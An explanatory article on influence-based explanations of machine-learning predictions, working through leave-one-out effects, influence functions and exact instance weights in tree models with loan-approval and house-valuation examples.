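# Showing decision makers the training cases that most influenced a model's decision

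## What an influence-based explanation is and who reads it

An influence-based explanation identifies the past cases that most affected one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model learns its prediction rule from records of these cases instead of getting it from a programmer. A bank may use such a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a valuation firm may use one to estimate a home's sale price.

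A loan officer might see that a model puts an applicant's chance of default at 64% and recommends declining the application. Beside that figure, the screen shows the incomes, debts and loan outcomes of five past applicants, four of whom defaulted and one of whom repaid. A property appraiser valuing a 100-square-metre home might see the model's estimate of £250,000 above the floor areas and prices of five past sales. Both people can accept the model's output or overrule it. How the five past cases can help them depends on how the software picked those cases.

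### Training cases and the leave-one-out effect

Each past applicant or sold home is a training case, which consists of known facts, such as income or floor area, and an outcome, such as a default or a sale price. A new case has no outcome yet, so the model predicts a probability or a price. Training adjusts the model until its predictions for the training cases are close to their outcomes. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. It is commonly the squared difference between the estimate and the sale price for homes, and a logarithmic penalty for loans. The logarithmic penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave a 90% chance to what then happened and about 2.3 if it gave 10%, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Retraining means repeating the whole procedure on a changed set of cases.

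The direct way to find out how much one training case affects a prediction is to delete the case, retrain the model, and compare the new prediction with the original. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. *Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter, introduces the idea by calculating the average income of ten people asked in the street, then checking how far the average moves when each answer is left out in turn. The procedure works for any model that can be retrained.

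Measuring every case's effect by deletion requires retraining the model once for each case. In the chapter's example, a model with 1,000 training cases takes a day to train, so the full set of deletions takes almost three years. Smaller models take less time. A public file of home-equity credit applications that researchers often use has 10,459 records, and at one minute per run the deletions would take just over a week, though the lender would have to repeat them whenever it updated the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) calls retraining for every case "prohibitively slow". *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that, for neural networks, finding one case's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means no fast general method is known. Practical systems therefore mostly estimate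 the effect, often with an influence function, a calculus-based shortcut that avoids retraining.

Researchers also disagree about what positive and negative influence mean, which can confuse readers. Hammoudeh and Lowd base the sign on a quality measure such as the loss on the new case. A training case with positive influence, a "proponent", makes the prediction better. Using this measure requires knowing the new case's outcome, which a loan officer doesn't know and nobody will ever learn if the bank declines the applicant. The officer can instead use the effect on the prediction itself: the prediction with the training case minus the prediction without it. A supporting case pushes the model towards the prediction it made, and an opposing case pushes it away. If including one past defaulter raises the new applicant's predicted chance of default from 62% to 64%, that defaulter supports the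 decline, even if the decline is a mistake. If the applicant would have repaid, the loss-based convention would count the same defaulter as an opponent. A predicted price has no two sides to support or oppose, so a positive effect means only that a past sale raised the estimate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measure the change caused by removing a training case, which gives supporting cases a negative number.

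Past defaulters usually support a decline and past repayers usually oppose it, but exceptions are possible. Koh and Liang, working with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, found training images of 7s that made the model less likely to recognise a new 7.

An influence list shows the few training cases that had the largest effects on one prediction. The screen's designer decides how many to show. *Influential Instances* points out that there is no clear cutoff between influential and non-influential cases, so a list of ten may contain only three that had much effect on the prediction.

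### A near twin with no influence

Suppose the appraiser's model is a straight line relating price to floor area, fitted by ordinary least squares to only the five sales on the screen. With these invented figures, the line is £50,000 plus £2,000 per square metre, so the predicted price of the 100-square-metre home is £250,000.

| Floor area of sold home | Sale price | Price on the line | Estimate for the new home without this sale | Leave-one-out effect |
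|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | £160,000 | £170,000 | £255,000 | −£5,000 |
| 80 m² | £230,000 | £210,000 | £244,300 | +£5,700 |
| 100 m² | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 | 0 |
| 120 m² | £270,000 | £290,000 | £255,700 | −£5,700 |
| 140 m² | £340,000 | £330,000 | £245,000 | +£5,000 |

The third sale, a 100-square-metre home, matches the new home on size, the only fact this model uses, and most appraisers would choose it first as a comparison. Its leave-one-out effect is zero because it sold for exactly the price that the other four sales imply, so removing it leaves the line unchanged. The second sale, an 80-square-metre home, is less similar to the new one but moves the estimate by £5,700, because it sold for £20,000 more than the line predicts.

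Koh and Liang explain the general reason using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. A training case has more influence when its loss is high, meaning the model gave its actual outcome a low probability. It also has more influence when the model can change to fit that case without fitting the other training cases much worse. A past applicant who looks almost exactly like the declined one, defaulted as the model would have predicted, and is one of hundreds of similar defaulters will therefore have almost no influence.

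Related training cases often act as a group, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the group's total effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing one of three hundred similar defaulters from the training data barely changes the prediction, but removing all of them may flip the decision. A list built from leave-one-out effects can therefore miss the entire group and show five odd, isolated cases instead.

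The table also shows why the word "influence" needs a definition. The new home's floor area equals the average of the five, so the estimate is the average of their sale prices, with each price given a weight of one fifth. Raising the twin's recorded price by £10,000 therefore raises the estimate by £2,000, although deleting the twin changes nothing. That one fifth is an instance weight, which Geertsema and Lu (2023) compute for much larger models in *AXIL*, and they state that it is not a leave-one-out effect. Li and colleagues make the general point that influence depends on which output one measures, what one does to the training case, and how one lets the model readjust. In their tests on a simple classifier of clothing images, changing any of these could reorder the ranking, even when they computed each quantity exactly. Two influence lists for the same loan can therefore differ without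 either containing an error.

### Neighbouring kinds of explanation

A similar-case explanation picks past cases because they resemble the new one, so the twin home would come first. A real example similar to the loan officer's screen appears in a tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research. For an applicant whom a small neural network rates "Bad", a method called ProtoDash picks five past applicants with matching profiles, the first of whom carries 78% of the total weight. The tutorial's code searches only among past applicants whom the network also rates "Bad", so all five were certain to agree with the new applicant's rating. The code also fills in the outcome row from the network's rating, so the row does not show whether those people repaid. The tutorial still has the bank employee treat the five cases as grounds for rejecting the application.

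Such a table is relevant to whether similar inputs get the same decision. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a financial institution's team that set out to answer this and three other questions with the toolkit. The table does not show which past cases made the model decide as it does.

Prototypes are typical examples, such as an ordinary repaid loan and an ordinary default. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe them as representatives of a data set or a class, which developers mostly select without using the model. A bank could show the same prototypes with every application. ProtoDash, however, uses "prototypes" for cases it picks for one applicant. Typical cases tend to have low leave-one-out effects, for the same reason the twin does.

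A counterfactual explanation describes how the same model's decision would change if facts about the applicant were different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The leave-one-out effect is also a counterfactual in the logical sense, but it describes how the result for the same applicant would change if the model had been trained without a particular case.

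Feature attributions divide a prediction among the new case's own characteristics, such as income and existing debt. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods. Geertsema and Lu describe training data as a table in which feature attributions score the columns and influence scores the rows. Neither can replace the other. If an attribution attributes a loan denial mostly to high debt, the reader still can't tell whether the model learned the effect of debt from three thousand loans or from three.

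### From regression diagnostics to machine learning

Statisticians studied the effect of deleting data points long before anyone used it to explain a model's decisions. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression, now known as Cook's distance. It adds up the squared changes in all the model's predictions when one point is removed. The influence function came from robust statistics, the study of methods that a few extreme values cannot easily distort. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) credits it to work by Hampel in 1974. Koh and Liang take their central formula from Cook and Weisberg's monograph *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). The data sets of that period were tiny, one of them with 24 points and 10 variables, and analysts used these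 methods for quality control, to check whether a result depended on a single unusual observation.

Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017. It relies on a matrix describing how the loss curves in every direction, which is far too large to compute for a model with millions of parameters, so they found approximations that never build it. They also used the method to trace individual predictions back to the training cases most responsible for them, whereas Cook's distance concerns the fit as a whole.

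### Three readers

The evidence that these explanations are useful is most direct for the developer who built the model. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission, after deliberately removing 20 of the 21 young children who had not been readmitted. This left only four children, three of them readmitted, and the model then misjudged many new children. The model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But the influence scores for one misjudged child did, because the four training children ranked highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next case. A developer who sees this knows to collect more records of children. The Alan Turing Institute suggests a similar audit for lending, which would look up the training cases behind rejections of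 minority applicants to see whether biased past decisions are driving them.

The person the decision is about wants something else from an explanation. Wachter and colleagues name three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what to change for next time. An influence list might help with the second if a supporting case has a wrongly recorded outcome or comes from a market that no longer exists. It does almost nothing for the third, because a declined applicant cannot change other people's loans. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, therefore direct their declined applicant to an explanation based on his own features. A bank also has reason to hesitate before sharing the list, because its rows are other people's financial records.

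The decision maker, here the loan officer or the appraiser, stands between these two. In the 2019 paper, the officer checks whether a recommendation is justified by looking at similar past applicants who got the same result. With an influence list, the decision maker instead checks whether the listed cases are a sound basis for the prediction. An appraiser who knows that the buyer of the 80-square-metre home overpaid for a view has a reason to go below £250,000. But an appraiser may mistake the list for a set of comparables, the similar sold homes that valuers normally work from. That appraiser will notice that the obvious match is missing and may conclude that the model failed to account for it, even though the model's estimate matches that sale to the pound.

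Poché and colleagues judge influential cases more relevant to the model than similar cases, but harder to interpret. They consider it unclear whether influential cases help people judge when to trust a model, and call for studies with users. *Influential Instances* calls a printed table of the ten most influential cases "not very useful", because a reader cannot see much in ten rows with many features each. The chapter recommends summarising what the influential cases have in common instead.

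## How past sales drive a house-price model's estimate

Measuring influence usually requires retraining or approximation, but some house-price models made of decision trees allow an exact calculation. Each estimate is the sum of past sale prices, each multiplied by its instance weight, like the one fifth that each sale had in the straight-line example. An appraiser with the full list of sales and weights could check the estimate on a calculator.

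### One tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on a home's recorded facts, such as whether its floor area is below 1,200 square feet. The training software picks tests that separate cheap homes from expensive ones, and these tests sort the past sales into groups called leaves. To value a new home, the model applies the same tests and returns the average price of the past sales in the leaf it reaches. If that leaf contains four homes that sold for $180,000, $190,000, $210,000 and $240,000, the estimate is $205,000. Each of those four sales has a weight of one quarter in the estimate, and every other sale has a weight of zero.

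A sale with a weight of zero can still have affected the model, because sales in other leaves helped determine where the software placed the tests. The weights describe the estimate once the tests are fixed, and the same is true of the larger models below.

Sales in the same leaf can also be poor comparables. The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values homes in and around Chicago for property tax, illustrates this with a small tree for the city of Ames. The tree puts a house built in 1997 in the same leaf as houses built in 1959 and 2008, on lots ranging from 7,837 to 19,645 square feet. The office says that "any appraiser seeing these comps would probably laugh at you". It addresses this by using more tests and more trees, so that the model can separate such houses.

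### Random forests

A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, often several hundred. The software fits each tree to its own random draw from the past sales. It draws with replacement, so one sale may appear twice in one tree's draw and not at all in another's. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, gives the weight of past sale i as

w_i = (1/s) × Σ_t ( b_(i,t) / Σ_j b_(j,t) )

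where s is the number of trees and b_(i,t) is the number of times sale i appears in the leaf that the new home reaches in tree t. Suppose a forest has three trees. A past sale shares a leaf of four sales with the new home in one tree, shares a leaf of two in another, and is in a different leaf in the last. Its weight is (1/4 + 1/2 + 0)/3, or one quarter. Sales that often share small leaves with the new home get the most weight.

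The formula is exact and comes from earlier work on a related kind of forest. Boström confirmed that the weighted sums match the predictions of the standard software. Forest weights are never negative, because each is an average of shares.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Tracing an estimate back to individual sales is harder with gradient-boosted trees because each tree depends on the ones before it. The model starts with the average price of all past sales. The software then fits a tree to the residuals, which are the differences between the actual prices and the current estimates. It multiplies that tree's output by a fraction called the learning rate, λ, adds the result to the estimates, and fits the next tree to the new residuals.

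Suppose λ is 0.5 and five homes, A to E, sold for $200,000, $220,000, $300,000, $340,000 and $500,000, an average of $312,000. Tree 1 separates A and B from C, D and E, perhaps by floor area. Tree 2 separates A, B and C from D and E, perhaps by year built. The new home is large and recent, so it is grouped with C, D and E in tree 1 and with D and E in tree 2.

The residuals of C, D and E are −12, 28 and 188, which average 68. Half of 68 is 34, so the new home's estimate rises from 312 to 346. D and E now have estimates of 346 as well, which leaves residuals of −6 and 154, averaging 74. Half of that is 37, so the final estimate is 383, or $383,000.

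All of these steps average, subtract or scale prices, so the result has to be a weighted sum of the prices. In the 2026 version of their paper, Geertsema and Lu track the weights with a matrix K_t, which has one row for each home's estimate after t trees and one column for each past sale:

K_t = K_(t−1) + λW_t(I − K_(t−1))

Every weight in K_0 is one divided by the number of sales, because the model starts from the average sale price. The identity matrix I gives each home a weight of one on its own price and zero on the rest. Each row of I − K_(t−1) therefore contains the weights that produce a home's residual, which is its own price minus its current estimate. Multiplying by W_t replaces each home's row with the average row for its leaf in tree t.

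For the new home, tree 2 adds half the average residual of D and E. D's price has a weight of 0.5 in their average price and 0.267 in their current estimates, so its weight in the average residual is the difference, 0.233. Adding half of this to D's existing 0.267 gives a final weight of 0.383. C is outside the leaf, so its price enters the residual only through the current estimates, which are subtracted. Tree 2 therefore cuts C's weight by half, from 0.267 to 0.133.

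| Home | Sale price ($000) | Weight at the start | Weight after tree 1 | Weight after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 220 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 300 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| D | 340 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.383 |
| E | 500 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.383 |
| Estimate | | 312 | 346 | 383 |

The weights add up to one at the start, and each tree moves weight between sales without changing the total. This is because a residual is the home's own price, which has a weight of one, minus an estimate whose weights also total one, so the weights in a residual total zero. If every past price were $10,000 higher, every estimate would therefore be $10,000 higher too.

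Individual weights can be negative, though. Suppose a second new home is small but recent, so it falls with A and B in tree 1 and with D and E in tree 2. Its estimate is 298, and its weights are 0.3 each for A and B, 0.217 each for D and E, and −0.033 for C. If C had sold for $30,000 more, this home's estimate would be $1,000 lower. A higher price for C raises the estimates that D and E receive from tree 1, because C shares their leaf there. Tree 2 then has a smaller gap to correct, and the new home gets the reduced correction even though its own estimate had risen less than theirs. The negative weight is correct, but an appraiser who sees it beside an ordinary sale will probably want an explanation.

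### The cost of one explanation

For a million past sales, the full matrix K would take up 8 terabytes of memory, but an appraiser needs only one row. To compute that row, Geertsema and Lu start each past sale's score at zero and go through the trees from last to first. At each tree, they reduce every sale's score by λ times the average score in its leaf. They then add λ/n to the score of each sale in the new home's leaf, where n is the number of sales in that leaf. After tree 1, they add the same amount to every score so that the scores total one.

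For the large, recent home, tree 2 gives D and E scores of 0.25 each. In tree 1, the average score of C, D and E is 0.167, so each loses 0.083 and then gains 0.167. C then has 0.083, and D and E have 0.333 each, for a total of 0.75. The 0.25 needed to bring the total to 1 is split equally among all the homes, adding 0.05 to each, which gives the last column of the table.

The evenly spread part is what remains of the starting average. After T trees, its share of the total is (1 − λ)^T, where λ is the learning rate. The share is large here only because the model has two trees. With 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.1, the settings in Geertsema and Lu's tests, it is less than 0.003%.

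Calculating the weights requires only the learning rate and a record of which leaf each sale fell into. The computation grows in proportion to the number of trees times the number of sales. With 100 trees on a fast desktop processor, Geertsema and Lu computed the weights for ten predictions in 0.08 seconds from 10,000 training cases and in 11.8 seconds from a million, so software could produce them while the appraiser waits.

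The result is exact only if the model minimises squared error, because with other common losses, such as absolute error, the residuals aren't plain differences of prices. It also fails under L1 regularisation, an optional setting that shrinks the leaf averages and sets small ones to zero, so they are no longer simple averages. If each tree uses only a random subset of the sales, the method requires a record of which ones, which LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, doesn't provide. If a developer trains the model on the logarithm of price, as is common, the weights apply to log prices, and the weighted sale prices no longer add up to the estimate in dollars.

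### Equal weights with opposite removal effects

D and E have the same weight, 0.383, and both sold for more than the average of 312. The next table shows the estimate recalculated with the same splits after each home is deleted in turn, to test whether D and E both raised it, as their weights and prices might suggest.

| Home removed | Its weight | Estimate without it ($000) | Effect of including it ($000) |
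|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 390 | −7 |
| B | 0.05 | 388.75 | −5.75 |
| C | 0.133 | 393.75 | −10.75 |
| D | 0.383 | 426.25 | −43.25 |
| E | 0.383 | 316.25 | +66.75 |

Removing E lowers the estimate to $316,250, as expected, but removing D raises it to $426,250. Without D, whose price is 340, E is alone in its leaf in tree 2, and the weight on E's price of 500 rises from 0.383 to 0.688. If E is removed instead, D gets the 0.688. The effect of removing D depends on how its price compares with the prices of the sales that take over its weight, and the overall average of 312 is a poor guide to that.

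The figure an appraiser needs depends on what is wrong with the sale. If a clerk recorded D's price as $340,000 when it was really $360,000, the appraiser needs the weight, which shows that the estimate should rise by about $7,700. If D was a sale between relatives and should never have been in the data, the appraiser needs the removal effect, which shows that the estimate should rise by $43,250. An appraiser who used the weight for the second problem would badly underestimate the change. An appraiser who saw D near the top of a list headed "most influential sales" might expect the estimate to fall when D is removed.

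A list should therefore state which quantity it ranks by, and preferably show its sign. The removal figures above capture only part of the leave-one-out effect, because the software could choose new splits if the model were retrained. Weights can help identify which sales matter under retraining, and in Geertsema and Lu's tests they mostly matched or beat rival methods at this. But a reader can't infer from a weight's size or sign which way removing the sale would move the estimate.

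Adding up each sale's weights doesn't help to find a sale that distorts the whole model. Geertsema and Lu prove that when every tree uses all the sales, each sale's weights across the estimates for all the training homes add up to one, so a bizarre sale has the same total weight as an ordinary one.

### What a top-five list leaves out

The example has five sales, so a list of five includes every sale. Real models spread the weight over many more cases. Boström measured this for a forest of 500 trees that predicts how chemical compounds divide between oil and water, using a data set of 4,200 compounds. On average, about 137 training compounds had some weight in each prediction, and the top five had 48% of the total weight. For a forest that recognises handwritten digits, using a data set of 70,000 images, 5,847 training images shared the weight, and the top five had 2.9%.

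Random forests in finance can also spread the weight across many training cases. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) describes a forest that estimates US corporate bond prices at the asset manager BlackRock. Closely reproducing an estimate took about 500 of the 7,500 past trades in the training data.

These counts depend partly on settings that have little to do with the market. In Boström's tests on a version of the compound data with fewer features, increasing the number of trees from 100 to 1,500 raised the average number of contributing compounds from 54 to 323, while accuracy barely changed. Requiring at least 30 compounds per leaf instead of one raised the average from 54 to 978 and made the predictions worse. More training data slightly reduced the average, from 62 with 500 compounds to 54 with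 3,500. Two valuation firms could train equally accurate forests on the same past sales, yet a top-five list could account for half of one firm's estimate and much less of the other's.

The list could easily show the share of the weight it covers, for example "these five sales carry 48% of the weight". An appraiser who saw 3% there would know not to base an argument on those five sales. The share is harder to interpret for boosted trees because some weights are negative. In the example, the small, recent home has four positive weights that add to 1.033, so a list of only those four sales would appear to cover more than the whole estimate.

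When the weight is spread this widely, a summary of all the weighted cases may be more useful than the top few. Rosaler and colleagues average the model's errors on past trades, using the weights for the new bond, so no one has to read through hundreds of trades. For one bond that the model priced badly, this weighted error was 36.67, about twice the average of 18.27 for all the training trades. For one that it priced well, the weighted error was 7.23. These two bonds were chosen as examples, but across the test data the model's actual errors also tended to be larger where the weighted error was higher.

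### Forcing a forest to use a few sales

A developer can also change the model so that a short list contains every case that enters the prediction. Boström's modified forest keeps only the cases with the largest weights and rescales those weights to add up to one. The splits still come from all the training data, though.

Using fewer training examples per prediction reduced accuracy modestly in most of Boström's tests. On the chemical data, the full forest had a root-mean-square error (which counts large misses heavily) of 0.796. The error was 0.988 with one compound and 0.822 with five. Fifteen compounds matched the full forest and about fifty did slightly better, at 0.788, so many of the small weights seem to have been adding noise. On the digits, accuracy was 97.2% with the full forest, 95.2% with five images and 97.4% with ten.

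Boström (2024) reports a less favourable result from a later test in *Examples*, the documentation for a software package that implements the method. Limiting a smaller digit forest to ten images cut its accuracy from 96.5% to 93.2%. A firm would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own model.

The same documentation applies the method to home sales in Miami. Limiting each estimate to five sales raised the typical error by about 1.5%, from $111,897 to $113,618. The exact difference is not very reliable because it comes from a single random split of the data, but it suggests that the limit can reduce accuracy only slightly for house prices.

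The effect on an individual home can be larger. For one that sold for $133,000, the full forest's estimate was $137,203 and the five-sale estimate was $128,643. The two estimates differ by more than 6%, although both were off by a similar amount. The five listed homes had sold for $168,000, $115,000, $115,000, $120,000 and $81,500.

Showing those five sales beside the full forest's estimate would be misleading, because their weighted average is $8,559 lower. The missing sales must on average have sold for more than $137,203, which a reader couldn't tell from the list. The printed weights are also rescaled, so the $168,000 sale's weight of 0.33 is larger than its weight in the full forest. In the digit forest, where the top five images hold 2.9% of the weight, rescaling makes each one look about 34 times as important as it was. A developer who wants to show rescaled weights should also use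 the five-sale estimate, so that the figures on the screen agree.

### Influential sales and an appraiser's comparables

An appraiser chooses comparables that sold recently and resemble the home in location, size, condition and features, then adjusts their prices for the remaining differences. *Comparables XAI* (2026) builds this adjustment into its explanations. An early attempt to get comparables from a model produced quite different homes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method for neural networks, which learn by making many small adjustments to their parameters. TracIn follows the loss on one chosen case during training and credits each training case with the reductions in that loss when the network learns from it. Replaying every step would be impractical, so TracIn uses copies of the network saved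 at different points in training. For each copy, it checks whether an adjustment that improves the fit to the training case would also improve the fit to the chosen case.

The Google team applied TracIn to a network trained on California house prices and looked up the strongest helpful cases for homes in Palo Alto, an expensive city in the San Francisco Bay Area. They called these "model-based comparables". The cases came from elsewhere in the Bay Area, but also from Sacramento and Los Angeles, and one was on Santa Catalina, an island off southern California also known for expensive housing. Some of these sales were hundreds of miles from Palo Alto, too far away for an appraiser to use in valuing a home there.

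The network may have been using those places to learn how prices behave at the top of the market, regardless of location. That would be reasonable, but it would make the list nearly useless as a set of comparables. Or some of the cases may simply have been hard to fit. In a separate test on text, Garima and colleagues found that cases the model got wrong showed up as strong influences on many unrelated predictions, and they filtered those cases out.

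The housing test is weak evidence about valuation. It covered 11 examples from Palo Alto, the network explained only 70% of the variation in prices, and the team offered it as an illustration of the method. Each record in the data set is the median value for a small census area, not an actual sale. TracIn's scores, as used here, measure how much each training record helped the model reach the correct price, which nobody knows for a home that has not sold.

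Cook County now shows homeowners a list of past sales based on a different calculation. The Cook County Assessor's Office's public website, the *Home Value Report*, displays the "top five most significant sales" for a home and the facts the model used about it. The office's launch statement, *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), presents these as the sales with the most impact on the home's value. The technical explanation it links to describes a similarity score, which is the percentage of trees in which a past sale falls in the same leaf as the home. In its ten-tree example, the two best matches each share six leaves with the home, while a similar-looking house built eleven years later shares only one.

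This score is closer than TracIn's to how an appraiser thinks, and facts that matter little to the model's estimates rarely affect it. But it is not an instance weight. A shared leaf counts the same whether it holds two sales or two thousand, although each sale contributes far less to the average in the larger leaf. A tree that changes the estimate by a few hundred dollars counts as much as one that changes it by thousands. In the five-home example, D and E would both score 100%, C would score 50%, and A and B would score zero despite having some weight. The score also doesn't show that removing D raises the estimate.

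The office could not simply switch to the exact weights, because it tunes L1 regularisation in its boosted-tree model (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2023), and that setting breaks the exact decomposition. The office describes its set of comparable sales as experimental and only loosely based on the published method. According to the website, staff review the model's values and may change them, and the five sales it shows are not the comparables the office uses when a homeowner appeals.

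## How past applicants drive a loan-approval model's decision

Most loan models predict a probability, and the calculation that keeps it between 0 and 1 usually prevents it from being a fixed weighted sum of past outcomes. A loan decision therefore rarely has exact weights like those behind a house-price estimate. Software has to estimate each past applicant's influence instead, and the standard estimate tends to rank unusual cases highly.

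### Which loan models keep exact weights

A random forest predicts an applicant's chance of default as a weighted average of past applicants' outcomes. Suppose the lender records each past default as 1 and each repayment as 0. The average in each leaf is then the share of defaulters, and Geertsema and Lu prove that the weights are calculated the same way as in a forest that predicts prices. The predicted chance of default is therefore the total weight of the past defaulters. If the forest gives a new applicant a 64% chance of default, past defaulters hold 64% of the weight and past repayers hold the other 36%.

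Boosted trees no longer have exact weights when the developer trains them with the logarithmic penalty, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes. These models add up scores on the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, and then convert the total to a probability. The starting score is the log-odds for all past applicants together. If one of five past applicants defaulted, it is log(1/4), or −1.39, and if four defaulted, it is log(4), or +1.39. The starting score depends only on how many applicants defaulted, so any fixed weights would have to be equal. No fixed weight works, because one default would require a weight of −1.39 and four would require a weight of 0.35 each.

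Geertsema and Lu prove this for any training data with at least three cases and both outcomes. Later trees could restore fixed weights only by cancelling the curvature exactly. They normally add more curvature, because each tree fits the gaps between outcomes and predicted probabilities, and those probabilities are an S-shaped function of the score. The effect of changing one past applicant's outcome therefore depends on the other applicants' outcomes.

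Geertsema and Lu reach a similar result for what they call ordinary neural networks. The first training step makes the network's inner parameters depend on the past outcomes. The network then passes those parameters through a curved function or multiplies them by other parameters that also depend on the outcomes, which produces squared terms that no fixed weighted sum can match. Their definition excludes networks in which later training happens to cancel these terms, and networks whose inner layers stay fixed while the developer fits only a final linear layer. Some of this second group have exact weights.

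### Estimating the effect of removing one applicant

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a much smaller change to the training data. Each training case z_i consists of an applicant's facts x_i and outcome y_i. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, such as its coefficients for income and debt, and L(z, θ) is the loss on case z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that give the lowest average loss over all n cases:

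R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Koh and Liang start by giving one case z a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), which shifts the best parameters slightly. Removing the case corresponds to ε = −1/n, which cancels the case's share of the average.

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast a quantity changes as that parameter increases. At the lowest point of the average loss, every slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z, θ̂) to these slopes, and the parameters have to move until they are all zero again.

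How far they move depends on the curvature. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that records how the slopes of R change as the parameters move. If the parameters shift by a small amount Δ, the slopes of R change by about HΔ. The new lowest point is therefore where

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. One case can't move the parameters far in a direction where the loss curves steeply, because even a small shift would make the model fit the other applicants much worse. The same case moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The calculation ignores products of ε and Δ because both are small.

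The last step converts the shift in parameters into a shift in the new applicant's prediction, f(x_new, θ). Setting ε to −1/n estimates what would happen without the case. Reversing the sign gives the prediction with the case minus the prediction without it:

effect of case z ≈ −(1/n) × ∇f(x_new, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Software can compute the part that involves the new applicant and H⁻¹ once, then combine it with each past applicant's slopes, so ranking thousands of past loans takes no retraining.

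The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point. Logistic regression meets this condition if the developer adds a small penalty on large coefficients. Most neural networks do not, so the estimate is less reliable for them.

### The new applicant's unknown outcome

Koh and Liang's own formula measures the effect on the new case's loss, so it works only when that case's outcome is known. They knew the outcome in their hospital-readmission test, so they could label the four influential children as helpful or harmful. The one child who had not returned to hospital strongly helped the prediction, and the three who had returned strongly harmed it.

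A loan officer does not yet know the applicant's true outcome, so the formula above uses the prediction f in place of the loss. The example lists in *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) instead treat the model's predicted outcome as the true one.

For yes-or-no predictions, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) prove in *AIDE* that assuming the opposite outcome reverses the sign of every influence score and multiplies all the scores by the same number. For an applicant with a 64% predicted chance of default, the scores that assume default are 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, times the size of those that assume repayment. Ignoring sign, the five largest scores therefore belong to the same five past applicants under either assumption. But a screen that shows only the highest positive scores would show entirely different people, so its designer needs to specify that positive means "supports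 the model's prediction".

### Two identical files with different outcomes

In logistic regression, the slopes of the loss for a past applicant are the applicant's facts multiplied by the model's error. With repayment recorded as 1 and default as 0, the estimated effect of past applicant i on the new applicant's log-odds of repaying is

(1/n) × (y_i − p_i) × x_newᵀ H⁻¹ x_i

where p_i is the chance of repaying that the model gives to past applicant i. The last part compares the two applicants' files, taking into account how firmly the other training cases hold the model in place.

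Suppose two past applicants, A and B, have identical files, and the model gives each a 95% chance of repaying. A repaid and B defaulted. The last part of the formula is the same for both, so only the model's errors on them differ. The table uses invented figures: 1,000 training cases, a value of 20 for the last part, and a new applicant with a 36% chance of repaying.

| Past applicant | Outcome | Error (y_i − p_i) | Effect on the new applicant's log-odds | Effect on the new applicant's chance of repaying |
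|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaid | +0.05 | +0.001 | +0.02 percentage points |
| B | Defaulted | −0.95 | −0.019 | −0.44 percentage points |

B has 19 times as much influence as A, in the opposite direction. The two files are equally relevant to the new applicant, and B ranks higher only because the model assigned a low probability to B's actual outcome.

If the 0.95 is accurate for this kind of file, about 19 of every 20 such applicants repaid. The 19 repayers each have an error of 0.05, and their combined error of 0.95 balances the one defaulter's error. A list of the five largest effects could include the defaulter and leave out all 19 repayers. The officer would then see evidence that applicants with files like this default, although 95% of them repaid.

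A clerical mistake has the same effect. If B repaid but someone recorded the loan as a default, the false entry creates the error of 0.95 that puts B near the top of the list. Koh and Liang used this effect to clean data. They reversed the labels on 10% of the 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, then ranked the emails by their influence on their own loss. Checking emails in that order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with the highest losses. Such a list is useful to a developer with time to inspect the records, but a loan officer usually can't check whether a stranger's loan from six years ago really defaulted.

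### The same odd cases on many lists

Barshan and colleagues measured how often surprising cases fill the lists. They trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits and found the five training images that most helped each of 10,000 predictions. Only 4,984 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. On average, the model gave these images a 27% chance of being the digit they were labelled as. With a small neural network for photographs, 4,869 different images filled the lists.

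In another test, a network that classified surnames by language correctly identified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training names, including Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, were Russian names that the network had wrongly classified as Japanese. They helped the network learn to recognise Russian names, but a reader would struggle to see what they have to do with Vasyukov.

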